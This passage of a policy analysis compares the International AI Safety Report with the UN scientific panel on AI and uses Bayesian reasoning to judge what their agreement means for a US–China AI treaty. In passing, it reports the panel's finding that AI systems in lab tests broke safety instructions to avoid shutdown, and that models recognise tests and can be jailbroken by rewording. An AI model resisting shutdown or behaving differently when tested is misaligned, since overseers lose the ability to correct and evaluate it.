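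The agreements on testing before release fit the explanation that only the wording changed, but that explanation is incomplete, because the list of dangers no longer included loss of control or discrimination. Policy then moved back towards intervention in 2026, when the administration sought early access to models and proposed an oversight board.

The evidence for a change of forum is stronger. A month after Trump signed the June order, his adviser at the UN dialogue was still emphasising adoption and growth. If officials had opposed global governance only because they doubted the risks, their position abroad should have softened as they grew more cautious at home. This evidence is inconclusive, because diplomatic positions often lag behind domestic policy and the September accord came later.

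If the unpublished testing framework covers biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, US policy has changed less than the speeches suggest. If the United States signed the Manchester Compact after Britain replaced "safety" with "security", that would suggest that the wording had been the main obstacle, although signing a vague text would commit Washington to little. If it rejected the compact and also let the September accord lapse, that would point to a deeper change of policy.

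A direct US agreement with China would be the clearest sign that the forum is the problem. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much without US–China cooperation on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An administration that rejects "global governance" could still present such a narrow deal as cooperation between sovereign states.

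## Disputes over the international AI assessments

Governments that want to negotiate over AI can draw on two international scientific assessments. Britain organised the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Experts control the text of both, so the disputes have mostly been about who takes part, who pays and which governments endorse them.

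### How the two bodies work

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired the Safety Report from the start. Its two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the first edition. Under those rules, the chair picks the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. A panel of government nominees meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If the nominees cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

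More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered, partly to complement the UN panel's work.

The UN panel's 40 members serve three-year terms that began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Its work ranges from AI research to jobs, human rights and child safety.

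The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the report's web page, the next UN dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, and the panel will prepare its first full annual report for it.

Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the preliminary text in about a month and a half, and parts of it show signs of haste. In the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in a later chapter it gives the date as 1940 and applies the figure only to the United States. In the disclaimer, it describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". These errors are harmless, but so few people had time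 to check the text that a more serious one could have got through, as the IPCC's glacier error did despite several rounds of review.

### What the reports found

Both groups of experts think that AI capabilities are improving faster than people's ability to test and control them.

| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Still improving, but "jagged", with failures on some simple tasks | No slowdown, and progress may be accelerating |
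| Software tasks AI agents can complete | About half an hour of human work, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier | Length doubling every four to seven months |
| Loss of control | Current systems cannot cause it, but are improving in relevant areas | The risk grows significantly as AI agents act more independently |
| Safeguards | Improving, but with significant limitations | Not keeping pace with capabilities |
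| Biological weapons | Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | AI lowers the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |

The assessments differ most clearly on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities for this. The UN panel did not repeat this in its executive summary and instead warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

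Some of the difference may reflect the cutoff dates. The Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, while the UN panel's figures run to May 2026. In between, Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser during 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models.

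Even the newer figures were soon out of date. The UN panel reported a top score of 88 per cent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In September, QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the fourth and hardest tier. An annual report on AI will describe weaker systems than those in use when governments read it.

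The two groups emphasise different weaknesses in safeguards. Bengio and colleagues focus on technical ones. Users can still get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into steps, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy but describe how developers can combine several imperfect protections. The UN panel also discusses models that recognise tests, but pays more attention to who does the testing. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, with no outside verification.

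The two reports give governments many reasons to worry about AI, but no agreed point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Negotiators therefore face something like the unknown threshold in the laboratory games.

### How far the two reports are independent

Bengio has a leading role in both groups, and at least four other members of the UN panel also worked on the Safety Report. The 2025 edition lists Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee, Hoda Heidari as a writer, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. Ludermir and Schölkopf advised on the 2026 edition too. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

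The UN panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report on the continuing improvement in capabilities, the reliance on developers' goodwill and the dilemma over waiting for conclusive evidence. On these points, the panel's report largely repeats the Safety Report and should not count as separate confirmation.

But neither edition of the Safety Report lists a role for most of the UN panel's 40 members, and these members, including some from China and Russia, had to accept the panel's text. Ressa said at a United Nations briefing on 1 July that a group this varied does not drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the report was "the minimum we all agree on". This is plausible, since the most contested claims needed the most negotiation. However, under the report's disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, and the disclaimer does not identify who disagreed or about what. Readers therefore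 cannot tell whether all 40 members supported the passage on loss of control or only a large majority did.

The UN panel's agreement still shows that Bengio's main concerns were acceptable to a much wider group, which included economists, doctors and specialists in human rights. It would support those concerns more strongly if a team without Bengio had started from the original studies and reached the same view.

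### What American backing meant

The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the panel for the 2025 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues. A list of panel members updated on 4 July 2025, more than five months after the Trump administration took office, still includes a Commerce Department official, though a different one, so the administration apparently did not leave the panel at once. But when the second edition came out in February 2026, the United States was the only one of the original 30 countries missing from the list.

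Bengio said at the time that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It was unclear whether they objected to the content or were just leaving another international project, and the Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment.

A government backs the Safety Report by nominating someone to the panel. The published rules have no step at which governments sign anything, so the word "sign" is slightly misleading. The nominee comments on drafts and is supposed to share and promote the findings at home, but the government does not have to endorse them. The 29 countries that stayed therefore committed to very little, and the United States gave up little by leaving. If US officials had objected only to certain findings, a footnote would have been the obvious remedy, assuming the 2024 rules on dissent still applied.

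The American absence also had little effect on the expertise behind the text. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. American scientists likewise kept contributing to the IPCC after their government stopped.

The vote on the UN panel reveals more about American motives. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel did not meet until March, so the United States cannot have been objecting to its findings. The best evidence of its reasons is Michael Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance in Delhi the same month as the vote.

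His objection fits a regulator better than a panel that can only review research. But the panel has some connection to governance, because the General Assembly requires it to present its annual report at the dialogue, where governments discuss policy. An administration that wants the UN to have no role in AI policy could reasonably see the panel as part of such a role.

The large majority in favour should also be interpreted with caution. Of the 193 member states, 74 abstained or did not vote, and the 117 supporters approved a list of names several months before they could read the report. Their votes are evidence that they wanted a scientific panel, but not that they accept its view of loss of control.

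Tanner and colleagues write that the UN convened all 193 member states for the first dialogue in Geneva in July. The United States sent an adviser, which took little effort and did not require it to accept the report, so its attendance is weak evidence that its views have changed. Still, it remains present at other governments' discussions of the panel's findings.

### Members, rules and money

The UN panel has also had critics who want the UN to play a part in AI policy. One is Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which the think tank published in June 2026, Oweke points out that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments widely agreed when they designed the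 panel that it should be independent of those companies, though they disagreed about much else.

Four members cannot control a panel of 40, and people who build advanced models know things that outsiders do not. The panel complains that developers see far more of their systems' behaviour than anyone else does. There is little sign that the four softened the published text, in which the panel criticises the concentration of AI development in a few firms and argues that safety should not depend on those firms' goodwill. The risk of influence is greater in narrow technical passages, where one or two members may be the only ones with detailed knowledge. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing members' financial interests and barring them from drafting passages about their own employers.

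Oweke's second complaint is that governments, unable to agree on detailed principles for the UN panel, adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, all member governments meet to decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decision-making. The UN panel can also issue short "thematic briefs" between its annual reports, and these receive less scientific scrutiny. Critics are likely to search the briefs for mistakes as well, so the panel needs a public procedure for correcting errors, like the one the IPCC adopted after the glacier affair.

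The panel's main answer to doubts about its independence is that every member, as a UN "expert on mission", has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise covers direct orders, but not the subtler influences that Crippa and Bayer suspected among IPCC authors, such as research funding and future jobs.

Funding is another source of doubt. The Tech Policy Press article objected to four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which grew out of the fortune of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Nothing in the report obviously favours the donors, but its acknowledgements do not include the amount or terms of each donation. Publishing the amounts would be an easy improvement.

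Paying for the panel from the UN's regular budget would end its reliance on a few donors, but would leave it more exposed to the United States, which voted against the panel and owes the largest share of UN dues. At the July briefing, Secretary-General António Guterres complained that member states do not always pay their dues in full and on time.

Governments also worried about the influence of UN staff. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and member states wanted them to give the panel only administrative help. Governments were unwilling to leave this job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat and handles its fundraising, while staff from several other agencies act as rapporteurs. People from the United Nations University help with drafting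 and answer to the panel on content.

The Safety Report also has this kind of dependence. The British government owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The government said in early 2025 that it would provide the secretariat until the report had a suitable long-term international home. Bengio has written that Britain agreed to give the scientists complete independence. But Britain is now seeking an international agreement on AI through the G20, and a government that opposes the agreement could portray the report as British advocacy.

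### Whether the definition of AI hides its makers

A more unusual criticism concerns the UN panel's definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act restored "designed to operate" in 2024, but the UN panel left it out and described AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act".

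Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI sound like something that arrived on its own, and that laws based on it could let developers avoid responsibility. The article blames the influence of Bengio's concern with existential risk, and argues that warnings about extremely powerful AI advertise the companies that make it for free.

Salvaggio's point about the definition is fair, and the panel could fix the wording by adding a few words about the people who design and train these systems. But Salvaggio goes too far in claiming that much of the rest of the report hides human responsibility. The panel writes that private firms decide what data to use, which safeguards to apply and when to release a model. It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and asks for legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. Salvaggio acknowledges one such passage, in which the panel traces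 harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

The effect on policy is also doubtful. The AI Act's definition does not mention human-defined objectives either, yet the law still places duties on companies that provide AI systems, such as reporting serious incidents. A treaty could do the same in its articles on obligations, whatever definition its drafters borrowed.

Critics object to the panel for opposite reasons. American officials think that international bodies exaggerate AI's dangers out of ideology, while Salvaggio thinks that talk of those dangers serves the industry. They agree only in distrusting the emphasis on loss of control, so new evidence on that subject would probably satisfy neither.

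### No veto and no commitment

Neither report has an approval stage, so no government can cut a sentence from it. If the UN panel had needed consensus among governments, the United States could have blocked its summary, as it helped block GEO-7's. The panel also produced its preliminary report in only about three months, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years.

A drawback of the international AI assessments is that no government has had to accept any of their findings, so observers have no record of which ones each government would have disputed. China had a nominee on the Safety Report's panel and has two members on the UN's, but its government has never had to decide whether it could accept the statement that reliable methods of control are lacking.

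Governments disagreed about this trade-off when they set up the UN panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to supervise the panel loosely and have more say in choosing its members. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence and largely got their way. Oweke sees dangers in both heavy government involvement and complete isolation, so the developing countries' request was reasonable. They may feel less attached to the findings because they lost the argument.

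Footnotes are a possible compromise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a council that could have added them to the UN panel's annual report. Under a stricter version, governments could publish written objections but not change the text. A government that dislikes a finding would have to object openly or let it stand, and other governments would learn something from either choice. The panel would need to limit the length of objections, or a determined government could obscure the report's findings with them.

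### Declining to recommend policy

At the July briefing, reporters asked repeatedly why the panel had recommended nothing. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera noted that the US government had just restored access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. An AFP reporter said the IPCC had spent years describing climate change without recommending solutions, and "it didn't work".

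Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. He said that facts get distorted when they are mixed with people's preferences. He cited the wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa said that the approach made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

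The co-chairs defended this rule as if they had made it, but the General Assembly's resolution left them little choice. It calls for reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Safety Report has followed a similar rule since 2024, and the IPCC has done so for most of its history.

The rule against making policy recommendations is a good one for a new panel. GEO-7's call to transform the energy system gave its opponents a policy to attack as well as a set of findings. But the rule protects the panel only from people who object to recommendations. The United States voted against the panel before it had written anything, and Saudi Arabia has fought IPCC findings for decades even though the IPCC does not tell governments what to do.

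The panel also follows the rule rather loosely. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", that the most urgent shift in governance is from policing content to regulating the systems that spread it, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. It assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for such risks. These are judgements about policy, though many people would agree with them. The Trump administration disputes the last two, and an American official could call the panel political by quoting them, without mentioning any of its evidence.

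The co-chairs' public statements add to the difficulty. In the press release accompanying the report, Ressa said the risks "to our species" are "too high" (United Nations, 2026), which is a judgement about how much risk people should accept. Bengio told reporters that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the panel. They are entitled to do so, but they are open to the same complaint of advocacy that the InterAcademy Council made about IPCC leaders. They could reduce the problem by leaving policy to others when they present the panel's work.

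The panel could help negotiators more, without recommending anything, by estimating what different measures would achieve, such as how many dangerous models outside testing would catch and how much it would delay releases. Governments would still have to decide whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The panel reports that evidence on how well existing rules work is thin, and it has listed the subject as a possible thematic brief. That brief would probably help treaty talks more than another warning about how fast AI is improving, because governments need to know what a promise would accomplish before they can bargain over who should make it.

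## How much assessment agreement should move a treaty forecast

Agreement among scientific assessments should raise a treaty forecast only if that agreement is more likely when a treaty is coming than when it is not. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, which depends heavily on how the agreement came about.

### The calculation

Call the treaty T and assessment convergence C. The probability that the assessments converge and a treaty follows is P(T) × P(C if T). The probability that they converge and no treaty follows is P(no T) × P(C if no T). Once a forecaster has seen the assessments converge, only these two possibilities remain, and dividing one by the other gives the new odds of a treaty:

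posterior odds = [P(T) ÷ P(no T)] × [P(C if T) ÷ P(C if no T)]

The left-hand bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the new evidence. The right-hand bracket is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a binding international agreement on AI a 10 per cent chance, and thinks the assessments would have an 80 per cent chance of converging if an agreement were coming and a 30 per cent chance if not. Out of 100 such situations, ten would lead to an agreement. The assessments would converge in eight of those ten and in 27 of the other 90. An agreement would therefore follow in eight of the 35 cases of convergence, or about 23 per cent.

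Now suppose that governments contest the assessments, but the assessments converge anyway because objectors leave or settle for vague wording. Convergence might then happen in 70 per cent of the situations without an agreement, or 63 of 90. An agreement would follow in only 8 of the 71 cases of convergence, so the forecast would rise to just 11 per cent.

A failure to converge is also less informative when assessments usually converge whether or not a treaty follows. If the probability of convergence is 0.8 when a treaty follows and 0.3 when it doesn't, failure cuts the forecast to 3 per cent. If the second probability is 0.7 instead, failure cuts the forecast only to 7 per cent.

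| | 0.8 with a treaty coming, 0.3 without | 0.8 with a treaty coming, 0.7 without |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if assessments converge | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Forecast if they converge | 23% | 11% |
| Likelihood ratio if they fail to converge | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Forecast if they fail to converge | 3% | 7% |

Contestation doesn't always make agreement on an assessment weaker evidence that a treaty is coming. If the pivotal states keep taking part, argue over every line and still approve a clear finding, their agreement is stronger evidence than a quiet approval. Such agreement might have a probability of only 0.5 when a treaty is coming but 0.1 when one is not, which would raise the forecast from 10 to 36 per cent.

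### What makes a good signpost

Intelligence analysts call evidence "diagnostic" if it helps them choose between explanations. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness. Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012) sets a stricter standard, defining an indicator as a set of conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without the event. Convergence among assessments fails that standard even at 0.3. A forecaster would do better to look for several signs at once.

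A signpost also needs a reasonable chance of occurring. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and turned their answers into 75 questions about events that might change estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Eight skilled forecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their estimates. On a measure that combines the two, an event scores poorly if it will almost certainly not happen, even if it would change the forecast greatly.

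Learning the answer to the best question they compared, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a poor response to them, would remove only about 6 per cent of the forecasters' uncertainty on average. These results concern extinction, so the ranking of questions does not apply to treaties, but the method does. In the illustrative example, learning whether the assessments converge would move the forecast by an average of nine percentage points if the likelihoods were 0.8 and 0.3, and by less than two if they were 0.8 and 0.7.

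### Where the probabilities come from

The likelihoods in the example are judgements, because the six environmental regimes that Andresen and colleagues reviewed are far too few to measure them.

The 0.8 is the easiest number to defend. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably agree that it is dangerous. This seems reasonable, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of convergence when no treaty is coming. The paper also cites a 2023 statement about the danger signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China. No treaty has followed in the three and a half years since, so experts can evidently agree for years without one.

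Published forecasts offer a rough guide to the prior. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, covers treaties that control or monitor the development of AI. In mid-2025, forecasters put the chance at 19 per cent by 2030, 30 per cent by 2035 and 40 per cent by 2040. A likelihood ratio of 2.7 would raise a prior of 19 per cent to 39 per cent, while a ratio of 1.1 would raise it only to 21 per cent.

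Such forecasts can be unstable. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires the two countries to have signed a treaty, a slightly easier condition to meet. In January 2025, 19 forecasters gave this a 35 per cent chance by 2030, but by August the Metaculus forecast was 26 per cent. The American turn away from safety may explain the fall, although a few people can move the result in such a small group. All these figures predate the 2026 summits between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

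A forecaster who starts from a published forecast has to avoid counting evidence twice. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, so people forecasting that summer could already have taken it into account. Only later agreement, such as that in the UN panel's July 2026 report, would justify adjusting their forecasts.

Forecasters could estimate the effect of convergence more directly by asking how likely a treaty would be with and without it. Metaculus once posed a similar question about a US–China AI treaty, using a ban or forced sale of TikTok as the condition. Eleven forecasters gave the treaty a 1 per cent chance if that happened and 5 per cent if it did not. They presumably saw a ban as a sign of bad relations, since it was unlikely to stop a treaty by itself. An event can help predict a treaty without affecting its chances, but a campaigner who wants to know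 whether a better assessment would make a treaty more likely needs an estimate of cause and effect.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains this difference and reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, they had done significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts Alexander consulted still ranked them below top human forecasters at these. An AI system's estimate of a treaty's chances "if the assessments converge" is therefore also closer to a judgement than a measurement.

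### False positives

A false positive here is convergence that no treaty follows. Some will happen by bad luck, but four things make them more common.

Agreement on an assessment is most misleading when it results from a dissenting state's exit. Suppose ten states must approve a summary by consensus, and approval fails because one refuses. If that state leaves, the other nine can approve the same text the next day. No government has changed its mind, and a future treaty has lost a potential member.

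Suppose the nine states together approve the text with a probability of 0.9 whether or not a treaty is coming, while the tenth, the objector, approves with a probability of 0.9 if a treaty is coming and 0.3 if it is not. If the two decisions are independent, consensus has a probability of 0.81 when a treaty is coming and 0.27 when it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. After the tenth state leaves, the probability of consensus is 0.9 in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the nine states' approval is no evidence about the treaty.

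If the departing state is pivotal, its exit should also lower the forecast, since in the coalition model no treaty forms without it. If the other states can do without the departing state and it would have obstructed the negotiations, its exit could instead help.

Diluted wording is harder to notice. As a text becomes vaguer, more governments can sign it regardless of what they intend to do, so the probability of approval approaches 1 whether or not a treaty follows. Governments can also use the same words for different things. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both sides spoke of stability, but the Council on Foreign Relations compared their official accounts and found that they meant different things by it.

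Reports that share authors and sources can make one piece of evidence look like two. If two teams work separately and each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, together they raise a 10 per cent forecast to 31 per cent. If one report just repeats the other, the forecast should rise only to 18 per cent. The Safety Report and the UN panel's AI assessment fall somewhere in between, because Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both but most of the panel's members had no role in the Safety Report.

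When fully independent panels agree that a risk is real, their agreement is good evidence and can be a major scientific result. But it may not commit any government to act, so it may raise the chance of a treaty only slightly. Suppose the agreement raises the probability that the risk is real from 60 to 90 per cent. If a treaty has a 12 per cent chance when the risk is real and a 7 per cent chance when it is not, the treaty forecast rises only from 10 to 11.5 per cent.

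### False negatives

Disagreement among assessments is not enough to rule out a treaty, because pivotal states can strike a security bargain without a shared assessment. The United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own experts when they negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences. Each used its own satellites and other technical means to check that the other complied.

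Arms control negotiations have sometimes used shared science too. In 1958, experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They were assessing whether a ban could be verified, not how dangerous the tests were. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

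An AI treaty could follow a similar path. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement led by the United States and China, with few parties and room for each of the two to verify compliance independently. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), countries shut down a dangerous AI system, treat the incident as a "warning shot" and agree to restrict the race, for instance by limiting the size of new training runs. An assessment could help governments understand such an incident, but they could be frightened by it without one.

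Many foreign policy specialists also think a US–China agreement would be the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral one. This was the most common answer in a CFR survey that ran from April to June 2026 and received 362 responses, reported in Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. More than 70 per cent thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent. The sample was not representative, and 84 per cent of those who gave a location were in North America. Brandt and Segal call a US–China agreement "a dim prospect" in their shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

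The two governments have nevertheless moved closer during 2026.

- In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- The first dialogue took place by late September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts it with Trump's public rejection of such limits.
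- After a summit in Washington that month, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned another dialogue for November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.
- On 19 November, the two leaders met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

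A forecaster who watched only the UN panel would have missed all of this. The panel could not have assessed the Shenzhen understanding, because the General Assembly limited its work to non-military uses. But none of these steps is a treaty. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. A rule about how armies use AI also might not count as controlling its development, which is the subject of the Metaculus questions. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave even a formal ban on autonomous weapons only a 5 per cent chance of an American signature before 2031.

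Because a treaty could come from such a bargain, the forecast should move less whether or not the assessments converge. Suppose half of all treaties come from security bargains, and that in those cases the assessments converge only as often as they would without a treaty. The probability of convergence when a treaty is coming then falls from 0.8 to 0.55. Convergence raises the 10 per cent forecast to 17 per cent instead of 23, and failure to converge lowers it to 7 per cent instead of 3.

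Forecasters can also be too pessimistic if they treat a fierce dispute over an assessment as a bad sign for a treaty. Governments have little reason to fight over a text they expect everyone to ignore, so a hard fight may show that they expect the findings to constrain them. Governments fought over country groups in Berlin 20 months before they adopted the Paris Agreement. They are now fighting over the IPCC's timetable, largely because its reports could affect their next climate targets.

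The way a government objects to an assessment helps to predict whether it will join a treaty. A delegation that bargains over wording probably expects to live with the result, while one that rejects nearly everything, as the United States did with GEO-7, is more likely to stay out. Detailed objections are still weak evidence that a government will join, because a determined opponent can also use them to waste time.

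### Five checks applied to AI

Five observable checks can help a forecaster to tell real convergence from the hollow kind.

| Check | What would show real convergence | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal-state participation | The United States and China both take part as governments | Partial, as the United States has largely stayed out |
| Formal endorsement | Governments adopt particular findings | None |
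| Change between drafts | Findings that matter to a negotiation survive government review | Untested, because governments do not approve either text |
| Negotiating mandate | Governments cite the findings when they open treaty talks | None, as there is no mandate |
| Domestic agencies | Agencies in pivotal states use the assessments' risk categories | Partial, and strongest for cyberattacks |

The draft superintelligence agreement describes the United States and China as the main actors "whose participation is key to any AI agreement". China has taken part in both the Safety Report and the UN panel, while the United States withheld its backing from the latest Safety Report and voted against the panel. American scientists sit on the panel in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not represent their government's position. An American nominee for the next Safety Report would be a modest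 positive sign. So would an American official discussing the panel's findings at the UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, which would mean more than just attending.

**Formal endorsement.** The UN voted on the panel's members before the panel had any findings to endorse. A stronger sign would be a resolution or joint statement in which governments accepted a particular finding, for example that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI systems. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could do this, but if it referred only to "risks and opportunities", it would be another case of dilution.

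Agreement on vocabulary should move a treaty forecast very little, because two governments can use the same name for a technology and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. For example, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

When governments must approve a summary, researchers can compare it with the draft to see whether an important finding survived. The finding of a "discernible" human influence on climate survived in a weaker form in 1995, while the figures grouping countries by income were removed in 2014. This check does not work for the two AI reports, because experts decide the final text of both. If the organisers published the government nominees' comments on drafts of the Safety Report, observers could at least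 see which findings each nominee resisted.

**A negotiating mandate that cites the findings** would be the strongest of the five signs, because governments would be connecting the evidence to a decision to negotiate, but it would also come late. Opening treaty talks makes a treaty more likely whatever the mandate says about science, so a forecaster should raise the forecast for the mandate and add only a little for the citation. The US–China dialogue is the most likely place for such talks to begin, but its stated purpose so far is to discuss risks and benefits. The ABC News and AsiaOne accounts of the September and November meetings mention neither international assessment.

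**Domestic agencies using the same categories.** AI comes closest to passing this check. American agencies are developing tests for cyber capabilities, one of the main dangers in both assessments, and Chinese law already uses risk categories from the Safety Reports. Loss of control is the main gap, since Trump's June order does not name it. If the unpublished American testing framework covers it, that would be good evidence that the governments are converging. Heuer recommends asking how easily someone could fake a piece of evidence. This evidence is fairly hard to fake because a government has to hire specialists and pay for computers to test AI models, which takes much more effort than signing a statement.

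The agencies may be responding to the same hacking incidents as the scientists, without having learned anything from the assessments. This hardly matters for a treaty forecast, because two governments that test for the same danger have something definite to negotiate about, however they came to worry about it.

AI partly passes two of the five checks. The agreement between the Safety Report and the UN panel therefore looks much more like the example with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.7 than the one with 0.8 and 0.3. On that judgement, the agreement should move a 10 per cent forecast by about one percentage point.

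The US–China talks justify a separate and probably larger update. If an incident channel is one and a half to two times as likely when a binding agreement is coming as when it is not, it raises a 10 per cent forecast to between 14 and 18 per cent. That ratio is also a judgement, and I kept it cautious because rivals often set up crisis channels without limiting their weapons. The forecaster should not add a similar amount for the Shenzhen understanding, since both came out of the same improvement in relations.

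Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A published text that defined "major military actions" and explained how each side would check on the other would justify raising the treaty forecast further, but another spoken assurance would justify almost no change.
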